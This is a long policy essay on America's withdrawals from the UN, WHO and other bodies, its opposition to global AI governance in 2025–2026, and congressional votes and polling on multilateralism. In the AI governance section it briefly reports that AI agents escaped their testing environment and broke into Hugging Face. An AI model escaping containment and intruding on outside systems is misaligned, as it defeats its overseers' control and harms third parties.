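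The UN cut its regular budget for 2026 to $3.45 billion, about 7 per cent less than the year before, and abolished some 2,900 posts. Schaefer credits American pressure for these cuts and for a 15 per cent reduction in peacekeeping spending. This is plausible, because Guterres proposed many of the cuts while the UN was running out of cash. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, replies that a smaller budget does not solve the problem if members still fail to pay their share.

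Schaefer supports withholding but thinks the administration uses it badly. He argues that the UN must know exactly what the United States wants and must receive money when it complies. In April the administration reportedly circulated a list of terms that included changes to UN pensions and fewer senior posts. Congress set its own conditions in the 2026 funding law, which holds back 10 per cent of the money for certain UN bodies until they make changes such as protecting whistleblowers. The law also requires written agreements giving American auditors access to the finances of organisations that receive American money. By June the State Department had not signed any with UN bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026).

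If the United States does not pay enough of its UN dues, it could lose its vote in the General Assembly in 2027. Schaefer doubts that the Assembly would excuse it, since exceptions are for countries that cannot pay. Losing the vote would not affect the American veto in the Security Council, which matters much more. But the American government, which complains that it has too little say over the UN's budget, would have even less.

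### Bills to leave the UN

Some members of Congress want the United States to leave the UN. The Texas Republican Ron Paul proposed this for years, and in June 1997 the House rejected his withdrawal amendment by 369 votes to 54. In July 2004 it voted 335 to 83 against his amendment to stop all American payments to the UN and its agencies. A less drastic bill passed the House in June 2005, by 221 votes to 184. It would have withheld half of American dues unless the UN made at least 32 of 40 listed changes. George W. Bush's administration objected that the bill would interfere with the president's control of foreign policy, and the bill never became law.

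The main recent bill to leave the UN is the DEFUND Act, which Senator Mike Lee of Utah and Representative Chip Roy of Texas introduced in 2023 and again in 2025. It would repeal the 1945 law under which the United States takes part in the UN, end all payments, and forbid a president to rejoin without the Senate's consent. No such bill has passed either chamber.

The UN Charter has no procedure for leaving, but other members could hardly stop a country from doing so. Indonesia left in 1965 and returned the following year. The United States would have more to lose, because it would give up its Security Council veto. The Council's binding decisions could still affect Americans abroad and American companies after a US withdrawal, so a sovereigntist who fears those decisions has a good reason to stay.

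### Leaving the WHO

The WHO's constitution does not say how a member can leave. Congress noticed this in 1948, when it authorised American membership by a joint resolution rather than a treaty. It reserved the right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided that American financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year". The WHO's members accepted these terms, which gave the United States a clearer right to leave than other members had. When the Soviet Union and its allies announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving, the WHO treated them as inactive members until they came back.

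Trump first gave notice of withdrawal from the WHO in July 2020, accusing it of mishandling the COVID-19 pandemic and deferring to China. The exit would have taken effect a year later, but Biden cancelled the notice on his first day in office. Trump ordered a new withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and the administration notified the UN two days later. In the order, he repeated his earlier complaints and added that China paid the WHO nearly 90 per cent less than the United States, despite having a much larger population. Most of that gap came from voluntary contributions. In 2024 the United States owed 22 per cent of the WHO's dues and China about 15 per cent.

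The withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect on 22 January 2026, but the United States had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, about $260 million. The administration argued that the 1948 resolution did not make payment a condition of leaving. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, called the unpaid exit a clear violation of American law but thought Trump would get away with it.

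Gostin's reading of the text is better, because Congress tied the right to withdraw directly to the promise to pay. That does not mean the United States is still a member. A country can leave an organisation and still owe it money, and the WHO has no practical way to keep a government as a member once it stops attending. Congress could insist on payment, but anyone else would find that difficult.

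The WHO's members cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. Louisiana and several other states had already passed laws against the WHO's authority, while California joined one of its outbreak-response networks within days of the U.S. withdrawal.

A later president could probably rejoin the WHO easily, because the 1948 resolution is still law. Schaefer, who thinks the WHO handled COVID-19 terribly, suggests that even as a nonmember the United States could benefit from some of the organization's work, such as a system that searches public sources for signs of new outbreaks.

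### The health regulations

Critics of the WHO also feared what it might be able to do in the next pandemic. Their fears concerned two documents, which bind countries in different ways.

The International Health Regulations require countries to prepare for dangerous outbreaks and report them. When WHO members amend the regulations, the changes bind every country that does not reject them by a deadline. An American president can therefore accept new obligations by doing nothing, without a Senate vote. Sovereigntists have more reason to be suspicious of this procedure than of most of what the WHO does.

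Members adopted amendments on 1 June 2024. Biden's administration had helped start the process by proposing changes in 2022, mainly to make governments share information about outbreaks faster. The final text created a new level of alert, a "pandemic emergency", which the WHO's director-general can declare. It also set up a committee to help countries carry out the regulations and a mechanism to help poorer countries find the money to do so.

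On 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. rejected the amendments. They said the changes would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions and would encourage censorship. The amendments took effect for most other members that September.

The regulations do not give the WHO power to order a lockdown. They define its emergency recommendations as "non-binding advice", and the amendments did not change that definition. But the critics had a basis for their concern, because one proposal in 2022 would have deleted the word "non-binding" and another would have committed countries to following the WHO's recommendations. Negotiators dropped both, but many critics kept attacking the early proposals after the text had changed.

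The claim about censorship has a little more basis. The amended regulations require countries to develop the ability to communicate about health risks, including by "addressing misinformation and disinformation". A government could meet this requirement by publishing accurate information, and the First Amendment would still limit what American officials could do. But the wording is vague, and a government could use it as an excuse to censor its critics.

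Rubio and Kennedy could have rejected only the parts they disliked, since the regulations allow reservations. In 2006 the United States accepted an earlier version with a reservation protecting the powers of U.S. states. By July 2025 it was already leaving the WHO, so it had little interest in negotiating another reservation.

### The pandemic agreement

On 20 May 2025, the WHO's members adopted the pandemic agreement, a separate treaty that binds only countries that ratify it. A year earlier, all 49 Republican senators had written to Biden, urging him not to support expanding the WHO's authority and saying that any such agreement would need the Senate's consent. Trump's January 2025 order ended American participation in the talks.

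Negotiators wrote one clause mainly to answer fears about sovereignty, and it explicitly denies the WHO the power that critics feared. It says that nothing in the agreement gives the WHO's staff "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies. It adds that the WHO cannot require measures such as lockdowns, vaccine mandates and bans on travellers.

The clause did not persuade them, and misreading was not the only reason. A later conference of member countries could adopt further protocols, although each would bind only the countries that accepted it. A future administration might also treat the WHO's advice as a reason to impose measures at home. No treaty clause can prevent that, and an administration could follow that advice without any treaty.

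The agreement's most demanding provision would require governments to quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. Manufacturers that joined the scheme would try to give the WHO access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they were making during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The concern that this could leave Americans short of vaccines is more reasonable than the complaint about lockdowns, although companies would take on the duty by contract.

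The details belong in an annex that negotiators have not finished. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the WHO's members adopt the annex, and 60 countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The negotiators missed their original May 2026 target, and the WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) appealed for help that June. In November they committed to finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Anne-Claire Amprou, a French ambassador, joined the leadership of the talks that month (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026).

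### Executive Order 14199 and the 66 bodies

On 4 February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14199, which ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council and banned funding for UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The United States' term on the council had already ended in December, so the order mainly stopped it from attending or seeking another term. The order also required the secretary of state to review every international organisation and treaty to which the United States belonged, and to report within 180 days.

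The results came five months late. On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing the government to leave 66 bodies, of which 31 belonged to the UN system and 35 did not. The full list in the Federal Register includes:

- climate and environmental bodies, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science, and the International Renewable Energy Agency
- bodies concerned with democracy and law, such as the UN Democracy Fund, the International Law Commission and the Venice Commission, which advises governments on constitutions
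- bodies that deal with women's rights and reproductive health, such as UN Women and the UN Population Fund
- security bodies, such as the Global Counterterrorism Forum and an agreement against piracy in Asia
- technical groups, such as the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group.

Rubio said that many of the bodies were wasteful or badly run, or duplicated one another's work. In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, he also accused many international organisations of serving a "globalist project" and said that they "actively seek to constrain American sovereignty". He objected, for example, to diversity requirements, campaigns for "gender equity" and "climate orthodoxy".

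Sovereignty explains only part of the list, because most of the bodies cannot make rules that bind the United States. The cotton committee collects statistics, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change writes scientific reports that governments may ignore. Rubio's complaints about waste and ideology fit such bodies better, and someone who shared his politics could reasonably oppose paying for them.

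The administration's choice of which organisations to keep supports this reading. Its budget request for 2026 included money for the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, both of which send inspectors to the United States, as well as for NATO and the UN agencies that set standards for aviation, shipping and telecommunications. These bodies intrude on American decisions far more than the cotton committee does, but the administration evidently thought they were useful enough to justify the intrusion.

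### How far the exits have gone

The memorandum told agencies to leave "as soon as possible", but leaving is simple in some cases and almost meaningless in others. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, for example, is an office of UN staff, so the United States cannot resign from it while remaining in the UN and can only stop taking part or paying. American dues to the regular budget still help fund some of these bodies, and withholding that portion adds to the arrears.

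The larger exits stand at different stages:

| Body | American decision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Council | February 2025 | No participation |
| UNRWA | February 2025 | No funding |
| WHO | January 2025 | Left on 22 January 2026, dues unpaid |
| UNESCO | July 2025 | Leaves on 31 December 2026 |
| UN climate convention | January 2026 | Leaves on 27 February 2027 |

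The day after the memorandum, the Treasury announced that the United States was also leaving the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in poorer countries. More exits could follow, since Trump wrote that his review of Rubio's findings "remains ongoing". By April 2026, according to Schaefer, the administration had announced decisions on only about a quarter of the organisations the United States had funded over the previous decade. In late October, the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) still described the country as withdrawing from more than 30 UN bodies.

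Congress has neither approved the exits as a group nor stopped them. It cancelled UN funding in July 2025, then passed a law in February 2026 that funded some UN bodies and set conditions on the money. Many members worry that China will gain influence as the United States leaves. China gave them some evidence in May 2025, when it promised the WHO an extra $500 million over five years. Other members support the withdrawals, and some question whether the United States should fund any UN body.

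The courts have given opponents little help. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration hold back about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved. In an early-stage ruling, the majority thought that the law on withheld funds probably prevented private groups from suing to release the money. A group suing to force payment of UN dues would face the same obstacle, although that case was not about leaving international organisations.

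Some foreign and legal critics have objected to the withdrawals on principle. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) said the withdrawals showed "disdain for the United Nations", but admitted that their practical effect was hard to measure because the administration had already stopped working with some of the bodies. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* argued more practically that the country would miss discussions about education, science and culture where it had an interest.

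Schaefer's criticism may carry more weight with conservatives, because he thinks the announced exits are defensible and often deserved. He objects that the administration mostly did not explain why it was leaving each body, which made the decisions look arbitrary. The lack of explanation also left large organisations unsure whether they would keep American support, even while the administration was trying to place Americans in senior jobs at some of them. He wants the government to publish its reasons, partly so that a later president who rejoined would have to say which faults the organisation had fixed.

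## The United States and global AI governance, 2025–2026

While Donald Trump's second administration was leaving existing international bodies, other governments were setting up new ones for artificial intelligence. The administration has opposed most of these efforts since its first month in office. But in September 2026 it agreed with China on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, so it accepts some international cooperation on AI.

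### Paris and New York, 2025

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a non-binding statement in favour of "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, and he warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian regimes. Britain, by contrast, complained that the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did too little on national security.

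In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can make rules. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the dialogue is a platform for discussing subjects such as safety and the needs of developing countries.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, spoke to the UN Security Council in September 2025, the day before the dialogue's launch. He rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance", as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports, and praised "the independence and sovereignty of nations". The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a commentary from an American think tank, took him to mean that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. In February 2026, 117 countries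 voted to appoint the scientific panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump made a very different proposal to the General Assembly. He said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors, with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

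Trump did not explain how the system would work. Software that searched scientific papers and trade records for signs of weapons work would not require foreign officials to enter American laboratories, so it would avoid the objection to foreign inspectors. It would also be less likely than inspectors to find a well-hidden programme. If it needed confidential data from drug companies, they would probably object, as they did to inspections in 2001.

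Trump's proposal and Kratsios's speech are compatible if the administration opposes international control of AI but is willing to use AI to enforce other treaties. Someone would still have to run the enforcement system and decide what counted as a violation. An American system would satisfy sovereigntists at home, but Russia and China would have little reason to trust it.

### Trump and the AI companies at the UN

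American officials continued to reject global AI governance in 2026. At a summit in New Delhi in February, Kratsios said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States still joined the summit's voluntary declaration. In June, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau attacked the "myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN and in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China had proposed. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that more than 20 countries supported an American alternative, which promoted AI as an engine of growth.

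Pressure for international rules grew that summer. In July AI agents built by OpenAI, a leading American developer, escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, supported the call. Trump replied on social media that the threat to humanity was a "hoax" and that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Leaders of more than 20 countries, mostly European, then urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China backed them.

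On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said his Justice Department would watch the technology instead, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", and compared people who feared AI with those who had warned about global warming. In the same speech he said "There is no global government", according to IANS's *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's no global govt'* (2026).

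Trump did not threaten to leave the UN. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (2026), by the former State Department official Esther Brimmer, points out that he thanked the Security Council for a resolution against Iran. Brimmer thinks Trump prefers one-on-one diplomacy to negotiating with many governments at once.

The next day, Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for much of what Trump had rejected. France had called the meeting, the Council's first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that such systems make dangerous biological, chemical and hacking expertise easier to obtain, which would make them a matter of international security.

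Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said they were right and promised to put the issue at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

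Kratsios answered that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance. He accepted international discussion of AI, but said such discussion "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", a remark quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

This warning was weak if applied to the Security Council itself, because the United States has a veto there. It makes more sense as a version of Jeremy Rabkin's worry that international bodies acquire new powers. An annual dialogue and a scientific panel could become the basis for a regulator, although the United States could refuse to join it.

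Amodei's requests did not depend on a UN regulator either. National agencies could agree on common tests and run them at home. Verification would be harder, since a government that distrusted another's tests would want to check the results itself.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also appealed to sovereignty. He said every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and warned against helping powers he did not name achieve "digital hegemony". China promotes openly available models, and many of the countries he was addressing might otherwise depend on American companies.

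### The incident channel with China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks on AI. On 20 September, two days before Trump's speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York to discuss trade and AI. Xi then visited Washington. On 26 September both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, due to meet in November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

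The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. But Trump said during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) observed that his position contrasted even with Xi's.

The channel is meant to let either government send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its models. In mid-November it was still unclear what would count as serious. Public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

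An arrangement like this gives a sovereigntist very little to object to, because it creates no international organisation, inspectorate or court, and the two governments deal directly with each other. It resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963. But each side must trust the other to report its own accidents. A government could hide one, and a company might not tell its government in time.

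In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. That goes further than an emergency line, and it overlaps with what Amodei had asked the Security Council for. But neither government would have to adopt the practices it learned about.

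It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November, but Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the meeting where they also agreed to talk about nuclear risks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This is weak evidence of a substantive agreement, because the report did not specify the guardrails.

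Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment included a way to check whether the other side was keeping it.

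The United States and China also remained rivals. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders did not resolve that dispute.

### The Paris Call and Trump's guardrails

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted another meeting on AI, where governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The text lists nine governments, including Britain, Canada and Japan, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

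The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to maintain ways of shutting down their models, including during training. The declaration has no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and a French safety group complained that it had no means of enforcement.

Sovereignty would be a poor reason for refusing to sign the Paris Call. Under the declaration, developers must meet safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so American agencies would set the standards for American companies. It creates no international regulator, and governments agreed only to explore whether a new "cooperation mechanism" would help. Someone who feared a gradual drift toward international control might object even to that. The declaration conflicts more directly with the administration's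 opposition to regulation, because it supports strict compliance with safety standards.

Trump had softened his language by then. Reuters reported that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen he said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but "we oppose any form of robust regulation". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) described him as opposing global rules that could constrain AI. These remarks leave room for an agreement with China on a few specific dangers, but very little for a general regulator.

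### Sovereignty, growth and rivalry

American officials usually combine three arguments against global AI governance, though each would lead to a different policy. The sovereignty argument is that foreigners and international officials should not decide what Americans may build. The economic argument is that regulation would slow a valuable technology, whoever wrote the rules. The rivalry argument is that limits would help China, especially if China ignored them.

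The administration's record at home suggests that the economic argument matters a great deal. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Concern for national sovereignty cannot explain that order, because those laws come from American legislatures such as California's. Kratsios's complaint about "bureaucracies" would also apply to a strict regulator in Washington.

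The administration still wants some government control over AI companies. In his September post Trump boasted of the "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" his administration already had over them, and he told the UN that the Justice Department would keep watch. He is therefore willing to claim authority over the companies but not to share it with an international body. This is a sovereigntist position, even if he wants to use the authority sparingly.

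Rivalry with China is harder to separate from the other two. Landau's attack on the Chinese-backed AI organisation was partly about who would lead it. China has been recruiting partners too, and Asia Times (2026) reported that it had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Vance made the strategic argument in a May 2025 interview, worrying that if the United States paused AI development and China did not, Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. This is the unequal burden objection. A pause that China also observed, and that the United States could verify, would answer it, but would not satisfy someone mainly concerned with economic growth.

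Rivalry also gives the two governments a reason to cooperate. China is the only other country with AI developers close to the American leaders, so a warning from Beijing is more useful to Washington than a declaration by governments without advanced models of their own. This helps explain why Trump could denounce global governance and agree to the incident channel in the same week.

### Conservatives who want limits on AI

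Some conservatives reject the economic argument and want much stricter limits on AI. The Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, along with labour groups and the Progressive Democrats of America, support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of the technology. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it, but the statement did not specify who would enforce the ban.

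A politician can support limits on AI without supporting international bodies. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, is the clearest example. In 2020 he called for abolishing the World Trade Organization and proposed that the United States leave it. In 2023 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that an American oversight body license advanced AI. Internationally, their plan relied on export controls and sanctions to keep the technology from China and Russia. Their 2025 bill would require developers to submit advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing before release.

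Hawley's approach would put American officials in charge of American companies, so it avoids most of the sovereignty objections. But it cannot stop a Chinese company from building the same system. Export controls might delay that company, but a more reliable way to stop it would probably require an agreement with the Chinese government.

A treaty between the United States and China, enforced at home by American agencies, would fit Hawley's record better than a UN regulator would. That is only an inference from his views on trade and domestic regulation, and his hostility to China could lead him to oppose such a treaty too. He has backed a bill to cut American AI research off from China, which would make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on testing.

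## Who holds these positions: votes in Congress and public opinion

Hawley's dislike of international bodies has a long history in his party. For over a century, Republicans in Congress have opposed binding international rules more often than Democrats have. The public is friendlier to these bodies than votes in Congress suggest, although Republican voters have turned against the United Nations since the early 2000s.

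### A century of votes

The political scientists Fordham and Flynn studied opposition to multilateralism, meaning general rules that coordinate three or more states whatever their individual interests. This is close to sovereigntism but not identical, since someone could dislike a general rule even if Americans interpreted it. They used five sets of data:

- the Senate's 1919 votes on Lodge's reservations to the Treaty of Versailles
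- Senate votes on international courts in seven debates between 1923 and 2002
- seven Senate votes on the Bricker Amendment in 1954
- the House votes on NAFTA in 1993 and the WTO in 1994
- 292 bills against the UN that members of Congress introduced between 1973 and 2018.

For each set, they estimated how party and ideology affected a member's choices. They measured ideology with DW-NOMINATE, a standard score based on members' votes that runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

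In 1919 more than 90 per cent of Republicans backed the Lodge position on twelve of the fourteen votes, while Democratic support never rose above 22 per cent. The dozen progressive Republicans came from a movement for labour rights and stricter antitrust law but voted like the rest of their party, so the objection did not depend on wanting a small government.

Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to oppose international courts in all seven debates. In 1935, 1946 and 1985, conservative Republicans were the most opposed. The recent party gaps are weaker evidence that Republicans object to international courts in particular, because by 2002 the parties disagreed about almost everything.

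Forty-three of the 48 Republican senators cosponsored the Bricker Amendment, compared with half of the senators from the former Confederate states. Many Republican supporters, including Bricker, later voted for the Civil Rights Act of 1957. This supports the view that race explains the Southern Democrats' position better than the Republicans'.

The study leaves out arms control treaties, which Republicans were often willing to support. Republicans were divided on several treaties, which shows how much their opposition varied.

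| Senate vote | Republicans against | Democrats against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1988 | 4 | 1 | Approved |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 26 | 0 | Approved |
| Nuclear test ban, 1999 | 50 | 0 | Rejected |
| New START, 2010 | 26 | 0 | Approved |
| Disability convention, 2012 | 38 | 0 | Rejected |

Democrats were less united on the World Court in 1935 and on trade agreements in the 1990s.

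### Bills against the UN

Most of the 292 bills would have cut American funding for the UN, and some would have taken the country out of it. Fordham and Flynn estimated the chance that a very conservative Republican in the House, with a score of 0.75, would sponsor or cosponsor at least one in a two-year Congress:

| President | Chance |
|---|---|
| Nixon, Ford or George H. W. Bush | 41% |
| Reagan, George W. Bush or Trump | 59% |
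| Any Democrat | 71% |

A Republican president seems to restrain these members, especially one who values international institutions. The end of the Cold War mattered too, since very conservative Republicans were nearly twice as likely to sponsor such a bill afterwards. Nixon and Ford governed entirely during the Cold War, so fear of the Soviet Union may explain part of the low figure for their group. It cannot explain all of the difference, because Reagan also governed entirely during the Cold War.

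Sponsoring a bill takes little effort and carries little political risk. Only ten of the 292 bills reached the floor, and one became law. Among all bills on international affairs in the same period, 21 per cent reached the floor and 3 per cent became law. The sponsorships are therefore better evidence of what members wanted their supporters to see than of whether they would have withdrawn the United States from these institutions if they had the power.

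### What the NAFTA and WTO votes suggest

Comparing the House votes on NAFTA and the WTO is meant to separate dislike of a policy from dislike of an institution. Both agreements lowered trade barriers, which conservatives generally favoured at the time, and mostly the same members voted on both, a year apart. But the WTO was a large organisation with a strong system for settling disputes, while Fordham and Flynn regard NAFTA as essentially two bilateral agreements.

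Conservative Republicans supported NAFTA far more than Democrats did, yet they were nearly as likely as liberal Democrats to oppose the WTO. Representative Duncan Hunter of California complained that the United States would lose its "bilateral leverage" and that small countries could outvote it. This suggests that some conservatives liked the agreement's purpose but objected to its multilateral form.

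The shift was modest, however. Of the roughly 175 Republicans who voted each time, 43 opposed NAFTA and 56 opposed the WTO. Other differences between the two votes could account for some of the increase. Howard Coble of North Carolina said he had voted for NAFTA but worried that the WTO would erode American sovereignty. His state also had many textile mills, and the WTO agreement phased out the import quotas that protected them. The WTO vote came three weeks after Republicans won control of Congress, when they had less reason to give Clinton a victory.

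NAFTA is also a poor example of an agreement that leaves sovereignty intact, because it had its own international panels and arbitrators. If conservatives had mainly worried about foreign judges, NAFTA should have bothered them too. The votes fit better with a fear of large organisations in which the United States has one vote among many.

*We've Been Here Before*, an essay in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, argues that the Republican Party's willingness to give the WTO so much power fitted badly with its defence of sovereignty. This criticism is fair to the party as a whole, since most House Republicans voted yes.

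### Districts that lost from globalisation

Another possible explanation for Republican opposition to international bodies is that foreign competition has hurt Republican voters. Fordham and Flynn tested this by comparing House districts. They expected members to introduce more bills against the UN if their districts had many factory workers, and fewer if their districts had many graduates and white-collar workers, who tend to gain from trade.

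Democrats followed this pattern, though the effects were small. Republicans did the opposite. Those from districts with few factory jobs, or with many graduates and white-collar workers, were more likely to sponsor bills against the UN.

The researchers could not explain this result. One weakness of the test is that it would count a district whose factories had already closed as having few factory jobs. But such a district is unlikely to have unusually many graduates, so the education result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that economic losses drive Republican opposition.

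### Why the position lasted

Fordham and Flynn think that group loyalty did more than the logic of conservative ideas to keep conservatives opposed to international bodies. Conservatives once favoured high tariffs and small military budgets, and they reversed both positions after 1945. They could also have justified a different view of international bodies, since a conservative can attack the International Monetary Fund as big government or praise it for restraining big government elsewhere.

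Politicians who change a long-held position risk offending activists who care about it. Members of Congress introduced versions of the Bricker Amendment 65 times between its defeat and 2018, although it had no real chance of passing. When Representative John Ashbrook of Ohio offered one in January 1978, he used his speech to praise Bricker, whom he had just introduced at a meeting of Ohio conservatives.

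Congressional leaders kept most proposals of this kind from reaching a vote. Every Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee between Lodge's death in 1924 and Jesse Helms's appointment in 1995 was more liberal than the party average. Presidents also used executive agreements to bypass the Senate. These practices protected international institutions, but they also let conservatives oppose those institutions without facing the consequences of leaving them.

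The theory explains why conservatives felt little pressure to change their minds, but many of them may simply have still found the constitutional arguments convincing.

Fordham and Flynn suggested that a real prospect of abandoning major commitments might make conservatives reconsider. The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 are an early test of that idea. Congress has kept some UN funding but has not stopped the withdrawals, so there is little sign of a reversal yet.

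### What the public thinks of the UN

In spring 2026, 54 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the UN, down from 57 per cent a year earlier, according to Pew Research Center's *Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably* (Fagan and Armeli, 2026). The figure was 76 per cent among liberals and 35 per cent among conservatives. YouGov's *International Institutions* (2026) found a similar gap by party that April, when 78 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans viewed the UN favourably.

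Republicans have become more hostile over time. The table combines two Gallup reports, *United Nations Seen as Necessary but Ineffective* (September 2025) and *Americans' Views on the Nation's Global Image and Power* (2026).

| Republicans who say the United States should | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| reduce its funding of the UN | 46% (2003) | 70% (2025) |
| give up its UN membership | 19% (2005) | 36% (2025) |
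| not act in international crises without its allies | 77% (1998) | 43% (2026) |

Even so, 63 per cent of Republicans told Gallup that the country should stay in the UN. But when the Napolitan News Service (2026) polled registered voters in April 2026, Republicans favoured leaving by 43 to 35 per cent. About a fifth of the Republicans in that poll chose neither answer, compared with almost none in Gallup's, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

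Republicans also disagree among themselves. *Americans Support Working Through the United Nations* (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2025) reports that two-thirds of Americans agreed that the United States should be more willing to make decisions within the UN, even if it sometimes had to accept "a policy that is not its first choice". Eighty-three per cent of Democrats agreed, as did 44 per cent of Republicans. Among Republicans, 62 per cent of those who support Trump's MAGA movement disagreed, while 63 per cent of the others agreed.

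The same survey found that 62 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered strengthening the UN a very important goal, the widest gap since the question was first asked in 1974. But 65 per cent of Republicans thought taking part in international organisations was an effective way to achieve American goals.

The wording of these questions matters a great deal. When Gallup offered people a choice of roles for the UN, only 19 per cent chose one in which countries must follow its policies, while 42 per cent wanted it to set policies that countries could decline to follow. So the two-thirds who told the Chicago Council they would accept compromise were probably not endorsing an organisation with power over the United States.

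### Why public support does not produce treaties

Support for particular agreements can also be broad. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Broadly Favorable to Participating in International Agreements* reports that in 2023, 56 per cent of Republicans wanted to join the successor to the Trans-Pacific Partnership. Trump had withdrawn the United States from the original agreement in 2017.

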